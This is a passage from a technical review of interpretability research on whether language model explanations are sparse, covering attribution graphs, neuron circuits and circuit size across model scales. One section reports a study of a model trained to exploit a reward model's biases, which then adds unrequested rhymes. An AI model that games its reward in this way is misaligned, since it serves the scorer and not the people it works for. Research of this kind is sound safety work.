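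The published diagrams are even smaller, because the researchers group related nodes by hand and show only the most interesting ones. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately did not test whether the parts shown in these simplified diagrams are sufficient to produce the behaviour. The diagrams leave out necessary but obvious parts, such as features that only indicate that the prompt is a maths problem.

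Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them a satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms. They conclude that a faithful description apparently requires an "overwhelmingly large causal graph". This supports the worry behind the argument for dense explanations only in the sense that the graph would be too large for a person to understand. A graph with several thousand nodes is already that large, but it is still sparse because it uses a tiny share of the 30 million features.

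### Are the graphs of larger models denser?

*Circuit Tracing* does not report that larger models have denser graphs, though some later papers cite it for that finding. The closest evidence is that Haiku had 235 active features per token, 2.7 times as many as the smaller model, and still had almost twice the error (21.7% against 11.5%). Matching the smaller model's error would probably take more active features or a longer list of learned features.

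But the researchers controlled how many features were active. In Haiku, that number rose as they lengthened the list of features, so they increased the sparsity penalty to lower it. They aimed for the low hundreds because graphs of that density were readable. They also trained the two transcoders on different kinds of text, and Haiku's list may have been too short to cover the concepts Haiku has learned. A fair test would compare the number of active features at equal error, with lists long enough that adding more entries no longer helps.

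Other comparisons in the two papers suggest that the larger model's features are better organised. Both models have similar families of features for adding two-digit numbers, but Haiku's are more precise, and Haiku solved all the test problems, compared with 98.6% for the smaller model. Haiku also uses more features that respond to a concept in any language. Sharing a feature between languages reduces the number of entries in the list, which partly offsets the entries added by the finer distinctions a larger model can make.

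There is much less evidence about models known to exceed 10^11 parameters. Goodfire did not report reconstruction error for R1, and it tested single features instead of complete explanations. Strengthening a "division" feature made R1 swap the operator in "What is 1024 times 2?", and strengthening an "answer quickly" feature shortened its reasoning. So one direction can still control a recognisable behaviour in a 671-billion-parameter model. However, strengthening some features further made R1 return to its original behaviour before its output became incoherent. Goodfire suspects the model detects the disturbance and corrects for it. If so, an explanation of the behaviour would also have to cover the parts of the model that make the correction.

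### What the error nodes hide

Interpretability researchers call the unexplained part of a model's activations "dark matter". Error nodes represent it in an attribution graph, and its effect grows with the number of steps. For example, an output might get 80% of its input from one feature and 20% from an error node, while the feature gets 75% of its input from the prompt and 25% from another error node. The completeness score, an average over both steps weighted by influence, is then 0.78. But only 0.8 × 0.75 = 60% of the influence on the output can be traced back to the prompt, which Ameisen and colleagues call the replacement score.

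An example graph from the 18-layer model has a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61, so 39% of the influence on the answer entered through error nodes. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the scores on the same prompt were 0.78 and 0.37. Cross-layer features help because they shorten the paths. In another example, the average path had 2.3 steps with them and 3.7 without. If a larger model solves problems in longer chains of internal steps, its replacement score should fall even if each step is explained equally well. For example, if 80% of the influence at each step is explained, only 33% would remain explained after five steps.

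Shorter paths can also misrepresent the model. For an analogy about Copenhagen and Denmark, the separate transcoders showed features for the city and the country strengthening each other from layer to layer. The cross-layer version collapsed this chain into features in the first layer, which makes its graph smaller but inaccurate about the mechanism if the model actually uses the chain.

Sometimes the error nodes hide everything of interest. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, the model refused a malware request in which some words had scrambled letters. Nearly all the nodes on those words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal. Longer lists of features raised the scores, with diminishing returns, and might cover more unusual text like this. But when Ameisen and colleagues disturbed the model and its substitute in the same way, the longest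 lists matched the model's response slightly less well than shorter ones. The match also got worse with every layer after the disturbance.

Training the transcoder to imitate the model's predictions doesn't solve the problem either. A review by Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and their co-authors from five organisations describes an attempt on GPT-2 in which the extra training improved the substitute's predictions but not its account of how the model reaches them. The KL divergence between the substitute's predictions and the model's fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705.

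The graphs omit parts of the computation even when there is no error. They treat attention as given. If a text contains "Aunt Sally" and later "Aunt", the graph shows that the model predicts "Sally" because "Sally" came earlier, but not why an attention head attended to that earlier word. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model internals, now offers graphs that include interpretable attention features, but for a model with 1.7 billion parameters. The graphs also omit inactive features. Haiku has features for being unable to answer, which are active by default for questions but suppressed by familiar names. Explaining why it answers a question about Michael Jordan therefore requires mentioning features that are inactive on that prompt.

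A more basic doubt is whether the features are part of the model or artifacts of the autoencoder. Shi and colleagues cite experiments in which autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common tests. Interventions like the swap from Texas to California are better evidence that features are part of the model, because they change its answer in a predicted way, but they cover only a tiny fraction of the millions of features.

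### Features that split

Longer lists of features add missing concepts and also divide concepts that a shorter list treated as one. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. The features became more specific as the list grew. A narrow feature can also take over part of a broader one, so that the broader feature covers only something like "US cities except New York and Los Angeles".

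This affects both counts. In the prompt about the "National Digital Analytics Group", three features respond to "Digital" in different contexts, although only the word's first letter matters for the acronym. The graph therefore has three nodes where a person would count one reason. The researchers group such nodes by hand, which shortens the explanation but takes judgement and loses information. Arranging the list of features in levels, with broad features above narrow ones, might avoid the problem.

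Dalili and Mahdavi prove that a common training penalty, proportional to the sum of the features' strengths, encourages splitting even when it is unnecessary. For example, describing a point at distance 1 from the origin, halfway between two perpendicular directions, takes a strength of 0.71 in each direction, for a total of 1.41. Adding a third direction that points straight at the point reduces the total to 1, which lowers the penalty. The proof does not cover methods that keep a fixed number of features, such as those used on GPT-4o and R1.

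Michaud and colleagues raised the concern in 2025 that features that fill a ring or a surface could take up much of a growing list. As a rough calculation, suppose that a ring-shaped feature appears on 1% of tokens and an ordinary one-direction feature appears on one token in a million, with equal strength. If n evenly spaced directions cover the ring and one is active at a time, the average squared error is about 3.3/n². Adding one more direction reduces that error by about 6.6/n³ whenever the ring appears. Training that minimises the total error should therefore assign about 40 directions to the ring before assigning any to the rare feature. A feature that fills the surface of a sphere should get about 140.

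The calculation assumes ideal training and an extreme difference in frequency, so it does not show how much of any real list consists of such fragments. But it does mean that 34 million features may not each represent a separate concept.

Fragmented features can also hide a simpler explanation. Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and their co-authors point to evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using a kind of trigonometry. Attribution graphs of addition instead show a table of separate features for combinations such as "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". The table may describe each sum correctly but miss a rule that covers them all.

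### Features that are nearly always active

A description with few active features is most informative when different texts activate different features. Lindsey and colleagues found some features that stayed active across different chat prompts. They studied a model trained to exploit the known biases of a reward model, a network that scores answers during training. One feature representing those biases was active on all 100 short prompts in a chat format, but on only one of them without the formatting. Of five related features, two were also active on every chat prompt, and the other three were active on 92%, 68% and 19% of them.

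The model tended to add an unrequested rhyme about its own poem. In one example, suppressing the bias features cut the probability of this from about 48% to 12%. An explanation of the rhyme should therefore include these features, even though including them does not show why the model adds a rhyme in one chat and not in another.

The objection is that a sparse description may hide a dense background that every prediction depends on. One answer, which also applies to the constant contributions in Oskin's model, is that anything present on every input needs to be described only once. That works well for half a dozen features. If a larger model had thousands of these background features, each explanation could still refer to them briefly, but describing them even once would be a large task.

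### From one prediction to the whole list

The explanation of a single answer can be short even when the full list of a model's features is long, and addition shows this most clearly. When Haiku completes "36+59=", some features track the final digits and others track the approximate size of the sum, and the two paths together give 95. Explaining that answer requires only the features active on that prompt.

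The model needs the intermediate features because no single step can produce a feature that is active exactly when the sum is 5. Before the threshold, a feature's score is one part that depends on the first number plus another that depends on the second. Its scores for 1+4 and 2+3 therefore add up to the same total as its scores for 1+3 and 2+4, so if it is active on both of the first pair, it must be active on at least one of the second. The intermediate features are for particular combinations, and different sums use different ones. Across all 10,000 additions of two numbers below 100, Ameisen and colleagues counted 2,931 prominent features in the 18-layer model. That is many times the number needed for one answer, but only 0.03% of the list.

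An account of the whole model would also need to include the connections between features. Ten million features form about 5 × 10^13 pairs, and every pair can interact through the residual stream because the features' directions overlap. Many strong connections seem to play no part in the model's behaviour. Even among positive weights above the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion linked features that were never active together in a sample of about 150 million tokens. For a single prompt, most of these connections drop out because one of the two features is inactive, but to describe the whole model, researchers have to work out which connections matter. Filtering by how often two features are active together removes much of the noise, but it also discards cases in which one feature matters because it keeps another inactive.

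The list of features can be larger than the model itself. Each cross-layer feature needs one direction for reading and one for each layer it writes to, which is about half the layers on average. For a model with GPT-3's 96 layers and width of 12,288, a list as long as Haiku's would contain about 18 trillion numbers, a hundred times as many as GPT-3 has parameters. Naming the 235 features active on one token and giving their strengths would take only about 7,500 bits by the description-length formula.

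The features also need labels. At one minute per feature, labelling 30 million by hand would take about 250 working years, so researchers need automatic labels for most of them. Labels are easy to get wrong. Even when studying addition, where they could check a feature on every possible problem, Ameisen and colleagues found that they had labelled a feature "the sum ends in 5" when it represented "6 plus 9".

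## Explanations in terms of single neurons

A learned list of features can contain more numbers than the model it describes, and it still leaves part of the model's activations unexplained. Neurons avoid both problems because they are already part of the model and together account for everything its feed-forward blocks do. Researchers turned away from neurons because they accepted the second premise of the argument for dense explanations. Anthropic (2023) wrote that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, and pointed to one in an image model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In the same year, researchers at OpenAI had GPT-4 write short explanations for the roughly 307,000 neurons of a GPT-2 model. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, only 5,203 of those neurons (1.7%) had explanations that captured more than half of the variation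 in their activation.

More recent work on larger models contradicts part of this account. Some studies measure circuits made of neurons, and others test whether a person can describe what a single neuron does.

### Two hundred neurons for a verb ending

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and their co-authors searched for circuits for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with 32 layers of 14,336 neurons each. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is", and after "The athlete that the managers like", it should prefer "does" to "do". For each of four sentence types, the researchers used 300 pairs of sentences to find a circuit and 40 other pairs to test it. Each pair has one sentence with a singular subject and one with a plural subject.

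The researchers ranked the neurons by their estimated influence on the logit difference between the two verb forms, kept the highest-ranked ones and set the rest to their averages. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness on average across the four sentence types. A neuron that matters at two positions in the sentence counts twice, so there are at most about 200 different neurons out of 458,752, or 0.04%.

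They also ran the reverse test, ablating only the circuit, and the model lost almost all of its preference for the right verb form. This rules out a large reserve of backup neurons, like the backup heads that took over in the indirect-object circuit. The test is weaker than Wang and colleagues' check, which also ablates subsets of the circuit.

### Why earlier neuron circuits looked dense

Much of the improvement came from using the activations of neurons rather than the outputs of feed-forward blocks. A feed-forward block in Llama first computes one activation for each of its 14,336 neurons, then multiplies these activations by a matrix called the down-projection to produce the 4,096 numbers that it adds to the residual stream. Earlier studies that compared "neurons" with learned features had used those 4,096 outputs. When Arora and colleagues used the activations instead, the circuits were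 about 100 times smaller.

For example, suppose only one neuron is active, at strength 2, and its output direction is (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The explanation needs one number before the down-projection but four afterwards, because the output is (1, −1, 1, 1). The researchers hypothesize that activations work better because neurons are a privileged basis and the coordinates of the output are not. So some of the evidence that neurons give dense explanations was evidence about the arbitrary coordinates of the output.

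The rest came from a better way of ranking neurons. Ablating 458,752 neurons one at a time would be slow, so researchers estimate each neuron's influence from a gradient, the rate at which the logit difference changes as the neuron's activation changes. Multiplying the gradient by the difference between the neuron's activations on the two sentences roughly predicts the effect of patching the neuron. The prediction is rough because the gradient can change between those two activations. Integrated gradients, the usual remedy, averages the gradient over several intermediate activations. This took ten backward passes here, and the results can still be noisy in deep models.

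The method that Arora and colleagues used, RelP, removes the curvature instead:

1. Run the model normally on a sentence.
2. Hold fixed the attention weights, the normalisation factors and the factor by which each nonlinear function scaled its input.
3. Calculate the gradients in one backward pass, halving them wherever the model multiplies two activations together.
4. Multiply each neuron's gradient by the difference between its activations on the two sentences.

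The halving prevents double counting. Neurons in Llama are *gated*, which means that each one computes two weighted sums, passes one through a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by the other. If the two factors are 2 and 3, the activation is 6. The gradient with respect to the first factor is 3, so its credit is 2 × 3 = 6, and the second factor's credit is also 6. Without halving, the credits would add up to 12, twice the activation. Halving the gradients reduces each credit to 3, so they add up to 6.

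RelP was used only to choose the neurons, and the faithfulness tests ran on the original model, so a poor approximation would have produced a worse circuit, not a falsely good score. Circuits of neurons chosen with integrated gradients were still somewhat larger than circuits of features from sparse autoencoders, but RelP closed the gap. The researchers also report that RelP was the best attribution method they tried on the MIB benchmark, and that further tests on two Google models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, support these conclusions.

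The connections are much less sparse. Among the top 1,000 neurons, which have up to 500,000 possible connections, the researchers needed about 100,000 to reach 80% faithfulness. The paper gives this as 10% of the candidates, although 100,000 is 20% of 500,000. Even 10% of 500,000 would give each neuron 100 connections on average. A person could read a list of 200 neurons, but not a diagram with tens of thousands of connections.

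### From Dallas to Austin without learned features

Arora and colleagues also repeated the example of the capital of the state containing Dallas, using the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. They kept every neuron whose contribution was at least 0.5% of the sum of the five highest logits, except 12 that they excluded by hand. This left 257 neurons. Oskin, using different counting rules, counted 53 direct contributors to a single prediction in a much smaller model, and 736 units after tracing backwards.

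From the 257 neurons, the researchers picked 23 with especially meaningful automatic descriptions and sorted them into six groups: capital, state, Dallas, Texas, "say a capital" and "say Austin". These match the groups of learned features that Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Multiplying a group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4 changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". When the researchers suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capital of another state.

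Across 50 questions of this type, changing the activation of one neuron in layer 23 was enough in most cases to make the model answer with the state ("Texas") instead of the capital. This is good evidence that single neurons can have a recognisable role, but it does not show that the 23 neurons explain the answer, because the researchers chose them for their clear descriptions and did not test whether they suffice. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

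### Deciding whether a neuron has one job

A circuit of 200 neurons is a short explanation only if one can say briefly what each neuron does. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published by Goodfire in October 2026, Cammarata argues that one usually can. A gated neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and Cammarata counts these two *poles* separately. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, Cammarata estimates that about nine poles in ten do mainly one thing, often with a few minor variations. Around 7% do two related things, and Cammarata cannot yet explain the remaining 2–4%.

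The audits compare the texts that activate a pole to find what they have in common. The answer depends on how weak an activation can be and still count. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. The answer also depends on what counts as a single concept. Cammarata describes a neuron that began by detecting the letters "iy" and, during training, came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata calls this pattern recursive generalization and considers it harmless, because each step follows from the last.

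Whether a mixture has a sensible history makes little difference to the size of an explanation, though, because a description of that neuron still has to mention all three patterns. Counting poles also makes the result look better than counting neurons would. If 90% of poles have one main job and the two poles of a neuron are independent, both poles have one main job in only 81% of neurons, and many of those neurons will have a different job at each pole.

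The rise from 1.7% to 90% also does not show how much clearer neurons have become, because the two figures are based on different criteria, models and tools. The 1.7% includes only neurons for which a short text predicted at least half of the variation, while the 90% is based on a judgement about what a neuron's activations have in common.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, 2026), used a stricter procedure on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. The researchers traced which earlier parts of the model drive a neuron in different contexts and which later parts use its output, then grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that was far more important than the others. For example, one neuron had a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes. The researchers accept that some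 neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

They also tested whether written descriptions predict what neurons do. Given a description, a judge model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would be active in a passage. This test is fairly easy because the comparison was with random text, most of which is unrelated to the neuron's subject. In a harder test, they replaced the neuron's real activations with ones simulated from the description. When a neuron was strongly active, this undid 73% of the recoverable damage from ablating it.

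In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at neurons' outputs as well as what activates them. One neuron in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An auditor who saw only the texts that activate it would find two unrelated subjects. Judged by its output, the neuron has one function, although its automatic description does not mention "John".

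| Study | Main model or example | What the researchers judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cammarata | Qwen3-32B | Texts that activate each pole | About 90% of poles have one main job |
| Tigges and colleagues | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Groups of circuits that use the neuron | Most neurons have one group, or one that dominates |
| Shone and Dunlap | Llama 3.1 8B, chat version | Concepts that the neuron adds on one occasion | Two unrelated concepts in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer |

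The last row gives a share of occasions, not of neurons. A neuron could add one concept on one occasion and an unrelated concept on another without lowering this share. The result is still useful for explaining a single prediction, where only what the neuron does on that occasion matters. An account of the whole model would have to list everything the neuron ever does.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what activates them and what they write, then tested them on practical tasks. The neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, and they steered models about as well as trained methods did. These results would be hard to explain if the neurons' apparent functions were only an illusion created by looking at the few texts that activate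 them most.

### Simple tasks and familiar texts

Subject-verb agreement is one of the simplest language tasks. Arora and colleagues partly address this limitation by repeating the search without paired sentences, measuring each neuron against zero instead of against its value on the other sentence in a pair. Neuron circuits were still considerably smaller than circuits built from the other units they compared, but this search used the same kinds of sentences. They also studied three tasks besides the state capitals task.

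The ablation method also means that the 200 neurons explain only the choice between "is" and "are". Setting the remaining neurons to their averages over similar sentences preserves whatever those sentences have in common, including most of the information the model uses to predict a verb. Producing the whole prediction takes many more neurons. Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 most active neurons in every layer, more per layer than in the entire agreement circuit, and zeroed the others. The model's loss, a measure of how bad its predictions are, rose by 2.9%.

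Those 320 were 7.8% of the neurons in the experts selected for a token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) points out that this leaves out an expert that is active on every token. Counting that expert raises the share to about 18%, or to 12% if one ranks all the active neurons together and allows the same rise in loss. It also reports that the share falls as models grow, while the number of neurons rises.

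They raise another problem with neurons inside experts. Such a neuron receives only the tokens that the router sends to its expert, so if the router has already collected the tokens about chemistry, any neuron in that expert will look like a chemistry neuron. In two mixture-of-experts models, the group sorted the tokens with an ordinary clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. They have not run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself. The objection also does not apply to Cammarata's 90%, because Qwen3-32B has no experts.

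The choice of texts also matters. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the LessWrong author testingthewaters (2026) asks for tests on nonsense, on attempts to bypass a model's safety training and on patterns that the model must learn from the prompt itself. A neuron can have one clear function on ordinary text but behave differently on these inputs. Safety researchers care a lot about such inputs, and the results above do not establish how neurons behave on them.

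### Attention and the residual stream

For "The athlete that the managers like", the model must carry the information that "athlete" is singular past a second noun, "managers". That takes attention, but the agreement circuits contain no attention heads. The heads run as usual while the researchers ablate neurons, and RelP treats their attention weights as fixed. Arora and colleagues therefore explain only the feed-forward part of the computation and do not answer this objection. The indirect-object circuit included attention heads but left out neurons.

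The residual stream is a separate difficulty. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues that typical models store extra features as overlapping directions in the stream but not in the neurons, because overlap everywhere would cause too much interference and the stream needs compression more. She adds that when Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues split a small model's weights into simple pieces, the feed-forward layers needed fewer pieces than they had neurons. Her claim concerns well-trained models near capacity, since a model with spare capacity doesn't need to compress anything.

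If she is right, neurons are a good basis for describing what a feed-forward block computes, but a poor one for describing how the model keeps the results until a later layer uses them. Shone and Dunlap partly address this problem. They moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning in most layers. A description of a neuron's output can therefore remain useful in later layers, although it does not identify which attention heads will read that output.

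Above 10^11 parameters, there is evidence that single neurons have functions that can be described, but not that a few hundred of them are enough to produce a behaviour. Cammarata reports results similar to those for Qwen3-32B in models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3. Arora and colleagues, who studied circuits, tested models only up to 9 billion parameters, less than a tenth of 10^11.

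### One job per neuron, many neurons per concept

Suppose a model has 20 neurons, each of which responds to one city in Texas, and no neuron for Texas itself. Every neuron has exactly one job. A later layer can still find out whether a text is about somewhere in Texas by adding up all 20, so the concept of Texas involves 20 neurons. The reverse can happen too. In the example from Shi and colleagues, one unit stores one feature as +1 and another as −1. Each concept has a single neuron, but the neuron has two jobs. (By Cammarata's method, it would count as two clean poles.)

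The Dallas circuit resembles the first case. Of the two neurons in the Dallas group, one responds mainly to Houston and the other to various places in Texas, so neither is specific to Dallas. One of the three neurons in the "say Austin" group is described as "words ending in 'un'". Automatic descriptions can be wrong, as the "John" neuron shows, but if these are roughly right, the model identifies Dallas from a combination of neurons that each do something broader.

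Shone and Dunlap accept that concepts are spread out in this way. They found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. But they argue that most of these neurons represent concepts related to the fact, so a person can still understand how the model stores it.

As a model grows, its neurons can become more specialised while each concept involves more of them. Cammarata retrained an image model, with some improvements to its design, at sizes that differed by a factor of 300. A small version has one neuron for many kinds of car, while a large one has separate neurons for specific kinds, so the concept "car" involves more neurons. If language models behave similarly, the share of neurons with one job could stay at 90% while the number of neurons per concept keeps rising.

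### What remains of premises 2 and 4

Premise 2 claimed that each unit takes part in many concepts and that each concept involves many units. The neuron studies are strong evidence against the first claim for feed-forward neurons, at least on ordinary text. They don't refute the second, and Shone and Dunlap's results on facts support it. But a concept that involves many neurons can still have a short description if those neurons have related roles. For example, if each of the neurons for Texas is about some place in Texas, a short phrase can describe the group, although anyone rerunning the test still needs the list. An explanation could only list the neurons if they had no describable role outside this one pattern.

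Premise 4, that a minimal explanation must name every unit that carries the concept, holds in a weaker form. For subject-verb agreement, the list of every neuron that matters has about 200 entries, which is long to read but covers only a small fraction of the model's neurons. For facts, many neurons may have to be changed because each supplies a necessary part, in which case the explanation must name them all. Alternatively, the neurons may hold spare copies, in which case a much smaller set could produce the answer, and the rest would need to be named only if the explanation had to be complete. Distinguishing these cases requires finding the fewest neurons that can produce a fact, as well as counting how many must be changed to break it.

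The connections are stronger evidence than the neurons that the explanation is dense. The test of connections covered only 1,000 neurons, about 0.2% of the model's total, but at 80% faithfulness each neuron still has at least a hundred connections on average. Labeling every neuron clearly would not reduce that number.

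## Circuit size measured as models grow

The agreement circuit in Llama 3.1 8B was measured at only one model size, so it can't show whether circuits grow with the model. That requires measuring the same behaviour in the same units at several sizes, which several groups have done, mostly between 70 million and 8 billion parameters. In most of their comparisons, the number of parts in a circuit rises more slowly than the number of parts available, or does not rise at all. But results often differ more between methods, and even between training runs of a single model, than between model sizes.

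### Connections in the Pythia models

EleutherAI trained the open Pythia models on the same text at sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, which makes them well suited to studying the effect of size alone. Tigges and colleagues looked for the smallest set of high-scoring connections that recovered 80% of a model's performance on each of four simple tasks, then counted the heads and feed-forward blocks in each resulting circuit. The correlation between this count and model size was 0.72 for both identifying indirect objects and verb agreement, 0.6 for choosing "he" or "she", and 0.9 for completing a span of years with a later year.

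A correlation gives the direction of a trend but not its rate. Pythia has six sizes in the range searched, so a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and only the last correlation does. The counts are also averages over all of training, including early stages when the models could not yet do the tasks. The search considered at most 5% of a model's connections. Since 5% is many more connections in a large model than in a small one, this limit would produce some of the correlation if the small models' circuits reached it.

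*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to suspect that they did. In its task, the model reads a sequence of random words such as A B C D, then some other words, then A B C, and should continue with D. The researchers removed each connection whose removal changed the model's predictions by less than a threshold. In the smallest model, nearly a third of the connections remained. The counts in the table are approximate because they were calculated from rounded shares.

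| Model | Connections available | Share kept | Connections kept | KL divergence from the full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 1,324 | 32.9% | 440 | 0.24 |
| Pythia-160M | 11,467 | 12.2% | 1,400 | 0.28 |
| Pythia-410M | 80,581 | 4.3% | 3,500 | 0.29 |
| Pythia-1B | 10,009 | 9.4% | 940 | 0.48 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 80,581 | 2.6% | 2,100 | 0.50 |

From the smallest model to the largest, the share of possible connections that are in the circuit falls by a factor of nearly 13, while their count rises almost fivefold. Much of the fall comes from growth in the number of possible connections. Connections run between pairs of components, so that number grows roughly with the square of the number of heads. Pythia-410M has 2.7 times as many heads as Pythia-160M (384 against 144) but seven times as many possible connections. Even if every head stayed in the circuit and kept the same number of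 partners, the share would fall. Pythia-1B has only 128 heads, close to the 160M model's 144, and the two models have similar shares.

Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B can be compared more fairly because they have the same number of connections to choose from. The larger model's circuit is 40% smaller, but the divergence shows that it is also a poorer copy of the full model. Bayat Makou and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each model, and the one for Pythia-1.4B is one step higher on their scale. One step changes a circuit's size by a factor of two or three, enough to reverse the comparison. The choice of words also affects circuit size. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits for rare words kept 3.2% of the connections, and circuits for the most common words kept 2.5%.

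### Counting the heads behind induction

Copying of this kind relies on induction heads. When a text contains "A B" and later "A", an induction head at the second "A" attends to the earlier "B" and copies it. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, counted the heads that attend to that "B" at least 50 times as strongly as they would with evenly spread attention, then ablated them together to confirm that they matter. Pythia-410M had 11 such heads out of 384, Pythia-1B had 3 out of 128, and OLMo 1B had 3 out of 256. OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters, about 1 billion of them active, had 4 out of 256. A model the size of GPT-2 small had between three and six, so the count did not grow with size across these models.

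These head counts depend on the cut-off of 50, however. Pythia-1B has 3 heads above 50 but 6 above 30 and 11 above 10, and its accuracy reaches zero only when all 11 are ablated. The accuracy test is also weak. Apart from the GPT-2-sized model, the intact models answer only 1–5% of the test sequences correctly, so "destroying" induction in OLMo 1B means lowering accuracy from 1% to 0.05%. In one control on Pythia-1B, ablating random heads in the same layers raised accuracy from 4% to 36%, and eight other random choices gave an average of 8%. If removing random heads can raise accuracy that much, a drop in accuracy is a poor measure of how much of the mechanism a set of heads contains.

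Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, asked how many ablations it takes to break a behaviour. He ranked a model's heads by importance and removed them in order until the model had lost 80% of its performance.

| Model | Heads available | Indirect objects | Induction | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 144 | 5 | more than 20 (no working circuit) | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 384 | 2 | 22 | 50 |
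| Pythia-6.9B | 1,024 | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 336 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 336 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 784 | 1 | 6 | 1 |

Between Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-6.9B, the number of heads in the induction circuit rises from 22 to 28, while their share of all heads falls from 5.7% to 2.7%. The counts in the last column depend heavily on the choice of factual questions, which here are those that every model in a family answers correctly. When Venkatesh instead tested Pythia-6.9B on all the questions in his set that this model answers correctly, the count fell from 93 to 4.

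The number of ablations needed to break a behaviour can fall as the size of its circuit grows, and vice versa. Suppose ten heads pass a signal along a chain. Removing any one of them breaks the behaviour, so the ablation count is 1, but an explanation has to include all ten. Spare copies raise the ablation count without making the smallest sufficient set any larger. A high count for Pythia may therefore reflect spare copies, and a count of 1 for Qwen2.5 may reflect a long chain with no spare copies.

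### One head, or a broken model?

Venkatesh attributes the difference between the two families to their attention design. Each head in Pythia computes its own keys, which determine where it attends, and its own values, which determine what it copies. In Qwen2.5, groups of six or seven heads share one set of keys and values, so removing a shared set of values disables the whole group. Ablation counts for the two families are therefore not comparable. Six ablations in Qwen2.5-7B could affect up to 42 heads, more than the 28 heads that had to be removed from Pythia-6.9B.

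Another problem is that the most important head for both indirect objects and facts in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 7B is in layer 0, the first layer. Ablation there cuts factual accuracy by 97% and 93%, respectively. The models may look up facts in the first layer, or the head may supply something that every later layer relies on, which would explain why it matters for two such different tasks. Venkatesh ablated random heads in the middle layers as a control and found no damage, but this does not separate the two possibilities, because damage to the first layer can spread through the whole model.

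A better check is whether the model can still predict ordinary text after ablation. Xu ran this check on a small model that had learned to retrieve a code word from earlier in the prompt. Ablating four heads in layer 0 cut accuracy on the task from 84% to 15% but raised the loss on ordinary text only from 1.71 to 1.82, so it located a circuit. Ablating all 16 heads in the layer cut accuracy to 13% but raised the loss to 3.96, so it mostly damaged the model's general ability to predict text. Without such a check, Qwen2.5's counts of 1 are weak evidence of one-head circuits.

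Venkatesh also acknowledges that the two families differ in training data, tokenizer and training method, so a fair test would require training matched models with and without shared keys and values. His figures for the smallest Qwen2.5 model are inconsistent, since the results table gives one ablation for facts and the text gives eight.

### Differences between training runs

Two models that differ only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data can have circuits of very different sizes. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured this by replacing the outputs of a few attention heads with their outputs on a second prompt that has a different answer. A set of heads counts as sufficient if the model then prefers the second prompt's answer more than 90% of the time. Across ten training runs of one language model, the smallest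 sufficient set had one head in some runs, two in others and at least three in the rest. The smallest set they found had one head in one run and five in another, although the two models were 99% and 97% accurate on the task. The researchers also certified, with a statistical guarantee, circuits of exactly two heads in a 1.5-billion-parameter model and exactly three in a 3-billion-parameter one. That one-head difference is weak evidence that circuits grow with model size, because training runs of a single model can differ by four heads.

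Part of this variation comes from counting whole heads against a fixed threshold. In a small recurrent network that He and colleagues tracked through training, the best set of three units rose just above the 90% threshold between two checkpoints, so the measured size dropped from four to three even though accuracy on the task barely changed.

The variation was milder in Xu's small model, which used between four and six heads for the code-word task in each of six training runs, though the layers differed between runs. At least one of those counts is too low, because in a run whose four identified heads were in the last two layers, ablating four heads in layer 0 did just as much damage. Heads can also change roles within a single run. Tigges and colleagues found that one head in Pythia-160M began copying names after 4 billion tokens of training and stopped after 30 billion, while the model's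 method for the task stayed the same.

### A task that takes more than a hundred heads

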